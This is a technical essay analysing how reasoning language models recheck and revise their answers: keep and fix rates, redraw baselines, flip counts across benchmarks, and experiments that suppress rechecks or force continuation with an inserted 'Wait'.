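Suppose the model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on any attempt. The probability of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $p(1-p)$, the same as that of a wrong answer followed by a right one. Averaged over all problems, harmful and useful flips are therefore equally common, however much the problems differ in difficulty, and the expected net effect is zero.

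Now let half the problems have $p = 0.9$ and half $p = 0.3$. A redraw of 1,000 answers would give these counts on average:

| First answer, then redraw | $p = 0.9$ | $p = 0.3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| Right, wrong | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Wrong, right | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Wrong, wrong | 5 | 245 | 250 |

The keep rate is 450/600, or 0.75, and the fix rate is 150/400, or 0.375. The model is twice as likely to end up right if it started out right, yet it has detected nothing. Three quarters of the right first answers came from the easy problems, where a second attempt usually succeeds too. Most of the wrong ones came from the hard problems, where it usually fails. In general, a redraw gives

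$$k - f = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{a(1-a)},$$

so $k$ is above $f$ whenever some problems are harder than others. A keep rate above the fix rate is therefore no evidence of checking.

A redraw also always has $f \le a \le k$. Yang and colleagues assumed this ordering when they built a single score for self-correction in 2024, because models do better on questions they can already answer. That reason is about the difficulty of the questions, and would apply equally to a model that couldn't check anything. Their score is 0.5 whenever accuracy doesn't change, so a model that redraws every answer gets the same expected score as one that never changes an answer.

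They say their results support the assumption, but their own tables contain an exception. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo's first answers were right 85.0% of the time and its keep rate was 81.7%. A redraw can't have a keep rate below the first accuracy, so the review turned more correct answers into wrong ones than answering again would have.

Reasoning models change their answers much less often than a full redraw would, but this doesn't rule out chance either. Suppose the model redraws only one answer in ten, regardless of whether it is right. In the example above, $k$ rises to 0.975 and $f$ drops to 0.0375, with about 15 harmful and 15 useful flips per 1,000 traces. A careful model could have the same keep rate, even though the harmful and useful flips here still cancel out.

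They cancel even if the model redraws more often on hard problems than on easy ones. What matters is whether, on the same problem, it redraws more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Let $q_w$ be the probability of a redraw after a wrong answer and $q_r$ the probability after a right one. The expected net effect on that problem is then

$$(q_w - q_r)\,p(1-p).$$

A perfect detector would have $q_w = 1$ and $q_r = 0$. With one redraw per wrong answer, it would raise accuracy in the example from 60% to 75%. On problems the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so even perfect detection would barely change accuracy. A small net effect on such problems therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at finding errors.

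The redraw rates can be estimated by having the model answer each problem several times from scratch. If the model solves a share $\hat p$ of $n$ attempts at a problem, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ comes out slightly too low on average, and multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects this. With ten attempts, the correction is about 11%.

Real repeat runs also produce flips in both directions. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a model that answered 200 MATH-500 problems twice, with no training or review in between. The model always picked the most probable next token, so in principle both runs should have been identical. But nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. When the experimenters ran the requests one at a time instead of 64 together, changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4, so most of the changes came from how the hardware processes many requests at once.

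Chance easily explains a split of nine correct-to-incorrect flips against six in the other direction. If each of the 15 flips is equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven happens about 61% of the time. In the full redraw of 1,000 answers, the difference between useful and harmful flips has a standard deviation of about 17, so a gain or loss of 1.7 percentage points would be ordinary. With one answer in ten redrawn, the standard deviation is only about half a point. Readers therefore need the number of flips in each direction, as well as the net effect, to judge how much of that effect could be noise.

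### Gains without error detection

If useful flips clearly outnumber harmful ones, a pure redraw is an unlikely explanation. It still doesn't follow that the model found its mistakes.

One alternative explanation is that more work went into the later answer. A model may state an answer after a quick estimate and then solve the problem properly, without testing the estimate. Suppose that on each problem the first answer has a 60% chance of being right and the later answer, independently, has a 70% chance. Useful flips then occur in 28% of traces and harmful flips in 18%, so accuracy rises by 10 points. Both $k$ and $f$ are 0.7, because the later answer doesn't depend on the earlier one. With problems of mixed difficulty, $k$ would again be higher than $f$, and the result would look even more like checking.

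Another is an informal vote, in which a model might solve a problem three ways and settle on the most common answer, choosing at random if all three differ. With the same mix of problems at $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.3$, accuracy rises from 60% to about 67% if no two wrong answers are ever the same. If the wrong answers always agree, it slips to 59.4%, because the common mistake usually wins the vote on the hard problems. Voting therefore works best when wrong answers are scattered, as they can be when the answer is a number from 0 to 999, and less well on a question with four options.

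*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) describes a method in which a model revises several answers to the same question and then takes the most common one. With this kind of vote, revision can improve the final accuracy even when it produces more harmful than useful flips among the individual answers, provided the harmful flips are scattered and the useful ones agree.

Extra working and voting both have limits on long problems, where finding the error would help most. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and any wrong step ruins the answer. Starting afresh each time, the model would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. If it could instead find its first wrong step after each failure and resume from just before it, it would need about 11 retries on average.

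Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, proved a more general version of this. In their model, reflection after each failed attempt marks one step as wrong, making that step less likely in later attempts. If reflection has a reasonable chance of finding the earliest mistake, at least after the model has repeated it a few times, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. If reflection finds only mistakes in the second half of the solution, it doesn't correct early errors such as misreading the question, and the chance of getting the first step right can stay unchanged for more than 1,000 attempts on a 20-step problem.

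However, their proof doesn't cover harmful flips, because the search stops as soon as it reaches a correct solution. In effect, they set $k$ to 1 and asked what determines $f$. A real model has to decide for itself when to stop, and it can be good at fixing wrong answers while also changing right ones to wrong ones.

### What to divide the flips by

Published flip rates often look further apart than they are because researchers divide by different totals. The easy set described earlier had 45 harmful and 25 useful flips in 1,000 traces. Suppose that every trace contains six candidate answers, and therefore five pairs of successive answers, with at most one flip per trace.

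| Divide by | Harmful flips | Useful flips |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 pairs of successive answers | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| All 1,000 traces | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| The 900 right or 100 wrong first answers | 5% | 25% |

The same 25 repairs give a rate of 0.5% when divided by all pairs, or 25% when divided by only the pairs that start from a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues found that useful flips were mostly below 2% of reflections, but their denominator was all pairs, so this doesn't mean that the models repaired fewer than 2% of their errors. Most pairs in an accurate model's traces start from a right answer and have nothing to repair.

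Counting by pairs also gives long traces more weight. A trace with 20 stated answers contributes 19 pairs, while a trace with two contributes one. Kang and colleagues found that models produce more candidate answers on easier problem sets, so a rate per pair gives more weight to problems where rechecks have the fewest errors to correct.

For the models they fine-tuned themselves, Kang and colleagues instead measured the probability that the next candidate answer is right when the current one is wrong, which ranged from about 0.04 to 0.06. This is a fix rate for one step, so it can't be compared directly with a fix rate for a whole trace. If each new answer has a 5% chance of repairing an error, five further answers give about a 23% chance of reaching the right one at some point, though the model may switch to a wrong answer again before the end.

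Rates per trace can understate harm in the same way. When Llama-3.1-8B reviewed its GSM8K answers in Zhang's experiment, it changed 44 right answers to wrong ones. That was 3.3% of all 1,319 problems but 19.1% of the 230 it had first answered correctly. Accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, because it also corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers.

Keep and fix rates avoid most of these problems, but they can be based on very few cases. In the GPT-4 experiment with 200 problems, only nine first answers were wrong, so each additional corrected answer would raise the fix rate by about 11 percentage points.

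## Rechecking that the model starts by itself

When a reasoning model rechecks an answer without being prompted, it usually ends up with the same answer. Kang and colleagues measured this in eight open-weight models. Four were trained with reinforcement learning: Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Mistral's Magistral-Small, and R1-0528, a later version of R1. The other four were trained on traces from larger models: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

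Each model produced 3,427 traces on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH-500. Over 90% of the transitions from one stated answer to the next confirmed the earlier answer, and changes from an incorrect answer to a correct one usually made up less than 2%. This pattern held for every model and benchmark, with or without reinforcement learning.

The pooled shares depend heavily on AIME. Each model attempted each of the 60 AIME problems 32 times, but each of the 675 OlympiadBench and 500 MATH-500 problems only once. AIME therefore accounts for 1,920 traces, or 56% of the total.

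"Confirmatory" also covers both rechecks that confirm a right answer and rechecks that confirm a wrong one. On MATH-500, where most first answers are right, a confirmatory recheck usually does no harm beyond adding unnecessary text. On AIME 2025, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got two thirds of its first answers wrong. It stated nearly four answers per trace, but its accuracy rose by only about a point, so many of its confirmatory rechecks must have confirmed wrong answers.

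### Harmful flips are rarer than useful ones

Their accuracy figures and answer counts also allow a rough estimate of how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. The gain in correct answers from first to final equals the number of useful flips (incorrect to correct) minus the number of harmful ones. All eight models gained correct answers over the pooled traces, so each made fewer harmful flips than useful ones, provided that the first and final answers are labeled correctly and that the model submits the last answer it states.

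Qwen3-8B made about 13,700 transitions in total, judging by its average number of answers per trace. It gained about 113 right answers, so useful flips outnumbered harmful ones by about 0.8% of transitions. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for R1-0528 and 1.4% for gpt-oss-20b, with the other models in between. If useful flips make up 2% of a model's transitions, harmful flips make up between 0.6% and 1.6%, depending on the model.

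These small shares are consistent with the larger changes in accuracy because the shares are computed over transitions and accuracy over traces. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B produced an average of 6.94 answers per trace, or about 2,970 transitions in 500 traces. The first answer was right in 461 traces and the final answer in 487. This gain of 26 is 0.9% of the transitions and 5.2% of the traces, and equals two thirds of the 39 first answers that were wrong.

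### Accuracy at the first and the final answer

The table shows the percentage of first stated answers that each model got right, with the change in accuracy from first to final answer, in percentage points, in parentheses. The three decreases are in bold.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 72.5 (0.0) | 65.0 (+2.9) | 89.2 (0.0) | 74.3 (+6.0) | 93.1 (+3.1) |
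| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | **53.3 (−1.2)** | 33.8 (+1.6) | 76.4 (+2.8) | 59.0 (+5.3) | 85.2 (+5.6) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 (+0.8) | 33.1 (+1.2) | 81.0 (+0.6) | 60.7 (+6.7) | 84.4 (+4.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 (+0.4) | 67.9 (+2.9) | 91.6 (+1.2) | 72.7 (+7.6) | 92.2 (+5.2) |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 (+1.7) | 66.2 (+2.6) | **92.8 (−2.1)** | 71.5 (+3.4) | 92.3 (+2.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 (+2.1) | 74.5 (+2.5) | 87.0 (+2.4) | 67.7 (+5.8) | 90.9 (+3.0) |
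| Magistral-Small | 83.8 (+0.4) | 70.4 (+2.5) | 93.2 (+0.3) | 68.9 (+8.6) | 94.0 (+3.0) |
| R1-0528 | 89.6 (+0.4) | 85.8 (+0.4) | **96.4 (−0.6)** | 78.4 (+4.2) | 95.2 (+3.2) |

Accuracy rose in 35 of the 40 comparisons, stayed level in two and fell in three. Kang and colleagues emphasize that the average gain is small and conclude that the first try matters most. This is a fair description of where the models' accuracy comes from, but a less fair one of how rechecking handles wrong first answers, at least on MATH-500.

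On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B repaired at least 26 of its 39 wrong first answers, and more if it also lost some right ones. Only 13 of its final answers were wrong, so it lost at most 13 of its 461 right first answers, or 2.8%. By the same reasoning, the minimum share of errors repaired ranges from 30% to 67% across the eight models, and the maximum share of right answers lost ranges from 2% to 13%. At Qwen3-8B's first accuracy of 92.2%, breaking even requires a fix rate nearly 12 times the share of right answers lost, and its fix rate was well above that.

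Redrawing the answer doesn't explain the result either. In the split least favorable to rechecking, 39 answers changed from incorrect to correct and 13 from correct to incorrect. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

These results depend on the labels for the first answers. If the labeller mistakenly marked 13 right first answers as wrong, which is under 3% of them, the model made only 26 real errors. The guaranteed repairs would then drop to half of those errors, and chance would produce the least favorable split about 5% of the time.

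On AIME 2024, by contrast, Qwen3-8B gained only 0.4 points, and no model gained more than 2.1. Even with net changes this small, many answers could have flipped in both directions.

The AIME accuracies also seem to come from fewer traces than the stated 32 attempts per problem would produce. For six of the eight models, every first and final AIME accuracy matches a whole number of correct traces out of 240, to within rounding, which suggests eight attempts per problem. If so, Qwen3-8B's gain from 81.7% to 82.1% is one additional correct trace. The other two models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b, have some accuracies that require a larger total.

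The drops are also small in absolute terms. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B went from 128 right answers to 125 on AIME 2024, again assuming 240 traces. On AMC, with 332 traces, R1-0528 went from 320 to 318 and R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 308 to 301. Only the loss of seven might be more than noise. If those seven harmful flips were the only flips, the probability of all seven going the same way by chance would be 1.6%. Any useful flips would make the loss less surprising, and one such result in 40 comparisons would not be unusual. Some of these traces may also have reached the token limit after stating a right answer.

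In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) go further than Kang and colleagues and call the solutions a model tries after its first "potentially detrimental". They attribute this to errors that multiply as a trace grows. Their remedy improves the first solution and discards later ones, and they report performance gains of up to 19.0% with 38% to 70% fewer tokens. Because the remedy makes both changes at once, those gains don't show how much harm the later solutions did. The table above gives little evidence of general harm, since most models on most sets ended slightly better than they began.

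### Stopping at the first answer

Kang and colleagues also checked the table's results with an experiment. They trained a small model to read Qwen3-8B's trace sentence by sentence as it was generated and to recognize candidate answers. When it found the first one, they stopped the reasoning and had Qwen3-8B write its reply. This shortened the output by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 80.9%. The average gain after the first answer was 3.5 points in the labelled data, so the two methods give similar averages.

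They disagree about where the gain occurs:

| | First answer, as labelled | Reasoning stopped at first answer | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7 | 76.9 | 80.2 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 97.4 |

On AIME and AMC, stopping the trace gives lower accuracy than the labelled first answers, probably because the small detector sometimes stopped too early, at a number that wasn't yet an answer. But that error should also lower accuracy on OlympiadBench and MATH-500, where stopping gives higher accuracy than the labelled first answers.

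One explanation is that the labels understate first-answer accuracy where answers are expressions or lists, because a model that has reached the right result in an incomplete form can complete it when it writes the reply. Another explanation is that the detector missed some first answers on these sets and stopped at a later, corrected one. If the first explanation is right, the real gain from rechecking is closer to 3 points than 5 on MATH-500, and less than half the apparent gain on OlympiadBench.

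In a variation, a second small model predicted from the question alone whether rechecking was likely to repair an error. If so, the trace could continue to the third answer. This reduced the average accuracy loss from 3.8 points to 2.9, but also reduced the token saving from 29.9% to 24.5%. Accuracy recovered by 1.6 points on MATH-500 but fell by a further 0.6 on AMC.

### More rechecks on easier problems

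Kang and colleagues found that the models checked more on easier problems, and concluded that their rechecking is poorly matched to difficulty. Averaged over the eight models, a trace contained 5.6 candidate answers on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2024. Magistral-Small had the widest gap, with 9.3 and 3.9 answers per trace, respectively.

Two of the eight models are exceptions, with fewer answers per trace on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 2.5 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on AIME 2024, while the difference for gpt-oss-20b was small.

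Whether the models recheck more on easier problems also depends on whether one counts the share of tokens or the number. According to the text, the models spent 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens after the first answer, although the average token counts in the appendix work out at about 15% to 41%. The share averages about 47% on MATH-500 and 22% on AIME 2024, which again looks like more rechecking on easier problems. But the models wrote fewer tokens after the first answer on MATH-500 (about 2,060) than on AIME 2024 (about 2,780), and each of the eight wrote more on both AIME sets than on MATH-500.

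The shares differ mainly because a model needs about 2,300 tokens to reach its first answer on MATH-500 and 9,700 on AIME 2024. Rechecking an easy problem takes a few lines, so a model can do it several times in the space of one serious check of an AIME solution. Qwen3-8B wrote roughly 400 tokens per further answer on MATH-500 and 1,100 on AIME 2024.

So models state more answers on easy problems but do more work after the first answer on hard problems. The effort on easy problems is also not clearly the wasted part. The eight models gained far more after the first answer on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024, although labelling errors may account for some of that difference.

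### Rechecks of intermediate results

The counts so far start at the model's first complete answer. On a hard problem, most of the trace comes before that answer, and the model may check dozens of partial results there. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, counted reflection throughout the trace. They tested Qwen3-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

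They split each trace at its line breaks and had GPT-5 label every step. A step counted as reflective only if it explicitly referred to the model's own reasoning and checked, criticized or revised it, as in "I should check" or "this approach might be wrong". A recalculation without such a reference didn't count, even if it caught an error. Reflective steps often made up nearly a third of the total or more. Their share was highest on MATH-500 for all four models, including the two that stated fewer answers there in the other count.

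GPT-5 then classified each reflective step, in context, as a change of approach or a recheck. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of reflective steps, with larger shares on AMC and MATH-500 than on AIME. So in the additional reflection on easier problems, the model was largely rechecking results it already had.

About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the model's earlier answer. In a typical example, from a counting problem much like the multiples problem above, the model adds and subtracts the sizes of overlapping groups, gets 770, writes that this seems a bit high, then rechecks every term and gets 770 again.

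However, the labelling rules make "confirmatory" broader than it sounds. GPT-5 could label a recheck successful only if the earlier result was wrong and the recheck exposed the error, corrected it and introduced no new mistake. It had to label every other recheck confirmatory, including those that missed a real error or created one. In the invented trace, the step that changes 47 to 41 would get the same label as a recheck that changed nothing. The 85% to 95% therefore includes an unknown number of rechecks that replaced a correct result with a wrong one.

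A human expert labelled 1,000 of the reflective steps under the same scheme and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7%. Most of the disagreements were over steps that GPT-5 had declined to classify. Of the steps that the expert labelled as rechecks, 11.2% were corrective, compared with 11.4% under GPT-5's labels. This is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the rules as written, but because the expert used the same rules, the comparison can't show how many rechecks did damage.

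Long and colleagues found a much higher rate of correction in a second set of labels from the same work. For a later experiment, they collected some 10,000 rechecks from traces on older AIME and AMC problems. GPT-5 judged about 30% of these necessary, meaning that the recheck identified an error or corrected a result.

The two analyses used different problems, and the second discarded cases that GPT-5 couldn't decide. The difference in what they counted may matter more. In the first analysis, a six-line check could count as several reflective steps, and only the step that exposed the error was corrective. In the second, GPT-5 judged a whole stretch of text around the sentence that began the check. If that explains the difference in results, rechecking an intermediate result helps much more often than 5% to 15% of the time.

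### Suppressing rechecks

If nearly all rechecks had no effect, removing them would shorten traces without reducing accuracy. Long and colleagues tried this on five sets of problems. They trained a small classifier to detect sentences that begin a recheck, and after each one they inserted a statement that the result needed no further checking and the model should move on to the next step.

When the inserted text was only "No need to check", the model often began checking again, sometimes repeatedly. A statement that declared the matter settled and pointed to the next step worked better, but some loops remained, so the detector was switched off for three steps after each insertion.

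When every detected recheck was suppressed, accuracy fell in 14 of 15 comparisons (three models on five sets), with average losses of 1.4 to 2.5 points. With 2,294 traces per condition, random variation alone would typically move each average by about a point, so no single loss is decisive, but so many losses are hard to attribute to chance. Either the rechecks as a group did some good, or the inserted sentence itself did some harm by assuring the model that a wrong result was right.

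They then suppressed only the rechecks that looked unnecessary. For each new recheck, a program retrieved the 30 most similar cases from the 10,000 labelled ones, matching on the words and symbols just before the check. If more than 80% of those cases had been unnecessary, the program inserted the statement. This kept 70% to 75% of the reduction in length. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third, all within noise. Many unnecessary rechecks can evidently be recognized in advance from the kind of mathematics that precedes them.

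Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), who are not the team that disputed the "aha moment", reached a similar result with a cruder method in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They studied reflections that only affirm what the model has already written, typically after a correct step. They used a second model to label reflections in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to 500 MATH problems, and compared the self-affirming ones with the rest. In a check on 20 problems, the labels were right only 80.6% of the time.

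The model tended to give a lower probability to the first word of an affirming reflection. To filter out these reflections, Liu and colleagues set the probability of "wait" to zero whenever the model was about to write it with a probability below some threshold, so the model had to continue with another word.

Their own illustration shows that a model can affirm a wrong answer. The problem asks for the number of ways to arrange three math books and five English books on a shelf if each subject must stay together. In the trace, the model multiplies 6 × 3! × 5!, gets 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct." The two blocks can stand in only two orders, so the answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440. Six would be the number of places where the math block could start if the English books didn't have to stay together.

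The next table compares these experiments. Accuracy changes are in percentage points, averaged over the sets in each experiment, and the sets differ somewhat.

| What the experimenters removed | Model | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first answer | Qwen3-8B | −29.9% | −3.8 |
| Every detected recheck | Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 |
| Every detected recheck | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −11.0% | −2.5 |
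| Every detected recheck | QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 |
| Rechecks that looked idle | Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.5 |
| Rechecks that looked idle | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −7.8% | −0.9 |
| Rechecks that looked idle | QwQ-32B | −8.9% | +0.6 |
| "Wait" with probability below 0.9 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −17.2% | −1.1 |
| "Wait" with probability below 0.9 | QwQ-32B | −9.6% | −1.0 |

Long and colleagues suggest that stopping at the first answer lowers scores more than suppressing rechecks because it also discards changes of approach, which hard problems need. They may be right, but stopping there also removes far more text. For Qwen3-8B, each 1% of length removed lowered the score by about 0.13 points when the trace stopped at the first answer, and by 0.12 when the experimenters suppressed every recheck. By these figures, the text after the first answer contributed about as much per token as the average recheck.

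Liu and colleagues report that length fell by 8% to 19% "with almost no performance loss" for five models, but they chose the best threshold for each model after seeing the results. At a fixed threshold of 0.9, average accuracy fell in all five, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Each fall is small enough to be noise, but together they suggest that even a hesitant "wait" occasionally helps the model reach a correct answer.

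They also tested a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that other researchers had trained to prefer short correct responses. It wrote about 40% less than the original on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and its average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.6%. Nearly all of that rise came from the school arithmetic in GSM8K, while accuracy on the other two sets changed by less than two points. Much of the original model's text was therefore unnecessary, at least after retraining. But the retrained model gave longer responses than the original to 6% of the MATH-500 questions, and in many of these it rechecked work that was already right.

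The losses from removing hesitant "waits" were largest on the hardest problems. At the 0.9 threshold, the five models lost 1.6 to 4.1 points on AIME 2024 (about 2.9 on average) but only 0.4 on MATH-500. The gains from first to final answer followed almost the opposite pattern, at 0.6 points on AIME 2024 and 3.8 on MATH-500.

Both results make sense if the useful rechecks on AIME mostly come before the first complete answer. When a model fixes a slip partway through a solution and then answers correctly, its first answer is scored as correct, and a count of changes after that answer leaves out the fix. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the "wait" experiment used only 240 AIME traces per model and removed some changes of approach along with the rechecks. Still, it is a reason not to conclude from the small gains after the first answer that rechecking contributes little on hard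 problems.

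## Rechecking forced by an inserted "Wait"

Budget forcing is the usual way to keep a model reasoning when it is about to stop. It can also cut a reasoning trace short.

### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1* while looking for the simplest way to build a reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of those traces correct. The team accepted this because they wanted the model to learn the reasoning process more than the answers.

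The resulting model, s1-32B, writes a special marker to end its reasoning and then replies. In budget forcing, an outside program controls that marker. To shorten a trace, the program adds the marker at a set number of tokens, as in the forced answers described earlier. To lengthen a trace, it blocks the marker when the model tries to write it, adds "Wait" instead, and lets the model continue. It can do this as often as the researcher likes. The method is still in use. *Budget Internalization* (2026), for example, discards the finished answer of a small Qwen model, removes the end marker and adds "Wait".

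In Muennighoff and colleagues' example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3. They report that the method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gain is from 15 correct answers to 17. The score of 17 is also the best result among five budgets. With exactly two insertions of "Wait", the model solved 16. If two answers flip and each flip is equally likely to be a correction or a new error, both will be corrections one time in four.

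Accuracy changed even less on the larger sets. On MATH-500, s1-32B scored 92.6% without budget forcing and 93.0% with it. That gain came from a cap of about 30,000 tokens, which made the model give its best guess when it was stuck in a loop. Inserting "Wait" twice left the score at 93.0%. On GPQA Diamond, two insertions raised accuracy from 57.6% to 59.6%, or four more right answers out of 198. Accuracy on AIME levelled off after six insertions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

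### Cutting short and carrying on

Graphs of budget forcing usually show accuracy rising with the number of tokens. Much of that rise comes from the part of the method that cuts traces short. In *ThinkBit* (2026), a paper on compressing models, for example, the uncompressed Qwen3-1.7B scored 74.2% on MATH-500 when cut off at 1,000 tokens, 90.0% at 16,000 tokens, and 90.2% with no forced answer. Accuracy rises because a larger budget lets the model finish its work, which has little to do with rechecking a finished answer.

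Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined cutting traces short and adding "Wait" separately on AIME 2024. When traces were cut short, accuracy rose with the length allowed in all four models tested, including two with no training on long reasoning traces. Adding "Wait" produced no steady improvement. In the published outputs, s1-32B solved one problem after one "Wait" but not after two, and another after two but not after one. Its accuracy rose at the fourth insertion and fell at the fifth.

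Wu also tested a version of R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, running it on the 30 problems three times. Its accuracy was 77.8% before any "Wait" was inserted and stayed the same after one and after two. The first "Wait" changed one of the 90 answers. After the second, the model repeated its previous response word for word 55.6% of the time. However, Wu added "Wait" to the model's output and sent the whole conversation back, which is closer to a second pass over a finished answer than to an interruption inside a trace.

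Accuracy gains after an extension may not come from corrected errors. *SkillFactory* (2025) let three versions of a small model reason for up to 4,096 tokens, then added a phrase that prompted them to continue. Overall accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.1 points. The clearest gains were on Countdown, where simply trying more combinations of numbers helps. Two of the three versions lost accuracy on GSM8K. Some of the improvement came from breaking the model out of a loop.

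*Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measured this kind of gain directly, but for a vote among several attempts rather than a single trace. In one condition, letting computation run past a 4,000-token limit raised accuracy by about 12.9 points. Votes that had previously produced no answer contributed 11.5 of those points, corrected wrong answers contributed 1.5, and lost right answers subtracted 0.2. With only an accuracy curve, the whole gain would have looked like better reasoning.

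### Forty forced rechecks in a row

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, looked at flips in both directions. They used 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and five models: an early version of QwQ-32B, three sizes of distilled R1, and LIMO, a model fine-tuned on a small set of long traces. After each model finished a solution, they removed the final answer and made the model continue for 40 more steps. Each step began with "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model assigned a higher probability at that point.

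| Model | Approximate accuracy before revision | Accuracy during revision | More common flip | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8% | rises, then fluctuates | useful | 72% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9% | rises, then fluctuates | useful | 70% |
| LIMO | 56.7% | rises, then fluctuates | useful | 54% |
| QwQ | 41.8% | falls steadily | harmful | 32% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0% | falls steadily | harmful | 58% |

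The starting accuracies come from a separate test in which the team voted between two solutions, which amounts to picking one. Useful flips stayed below 10% in every model. In the three models that improved, the rate of useful flips stopped rising after about ten steps.

The low starting accuracy of the two weaker models makes their decline more striking. R1-Distill-1.5B started with about three wrong answers for every right one, so its accuracy could fall only if the share of right answers it lost was more than roughly three times the share of wrong answers it corrected. Answering again from scratch would have left its accuracy unchanged on average, so forced continuation did worse than a fresh attempt would have. Some of the decline may come from repetitive or broken text, which lowers accuracy without any reconsideration.

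QwQ kept only 32% of its wrong answers, but this didn't help it much because it corrected few of the rest. It must have replaced about half or more of its wrong answers with other wrong answers or with no usable answer.

Zeng and colleagues also compared forced revision with independent attempts. For both QwQ and R1-Distill-32B, sampling fresh solutions was more likely to produce at least one right answer than using the same number of tokens to revise a single solution. A model that continues its own trace still has its mistake and the reasoning that led to it in context, and R1-Distill-32B usually repeated the same wrong answer.

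### Where accuracy turns down

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced three small distilled R1 models to continue on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 in three set-ups. In the first, they varied only how many times they inserted "Wait". In the second, they inserted it until the trace reached an exact number of tokens, from 256 to 16,384, and then made the model answer. In the third, they treated the same token counts as minimums. Accuracy eventually fell in all three set-ups.

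They report accuracies, not flips, but the accuracies give the net change. With repeated insertions of "Wait", R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had these results on the 1,320 problems they used from GSM8K:

| Average length of reasoning | Accuracy | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 385 tokens (no insertion) | 82.2% | |
| 1,100 tokens | 87.3% | +67 |
| 15,980 tokens | 70.3% | −224 |

On MATH-500, the same model's accuracy rose 1.5 points from 83.2% to a peak at about 5,000 tokens, then fell to 78.3% by 16,000. The peak came at about three times the model's normal length on GSM8K and twice its normal length on MATH-500. The number of tokens at which further reasoning starts to lower accuracy is therefore not fixed. For the much larger R1-Distill-32B on AIME, Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 10,000 tokens but did not steadily decline.

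Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are an illusion. They represent the model's answers as one bell curve and the reward for an answer as another. If $d$ is the distance between the centers of the two curves and $v$ is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}.$$

If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, scattering its answers more widely initially raises the expected reward, because some of them land near the target. The reward peaks when the variance of the answers, $v$, equals $d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the typical answer to the right one. Beyond that point, most answers land too far away on either side. On this account, each "Wait" mainly increases the scatter without improving the reasoning.

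This explains a decline better than a gain. In the formula, more scatter helps only when the typical answer is some way off and can only hurt when it is right, and on GSM8K the model was already right 82.2% of the time. The bell curve also treats near misses as partly right, whereas an answer of 46 is marked wrong when the right answer is 47. Extra working is a simpler explanation for the 67 additional right answers, since 385 tokens is a very short trace.

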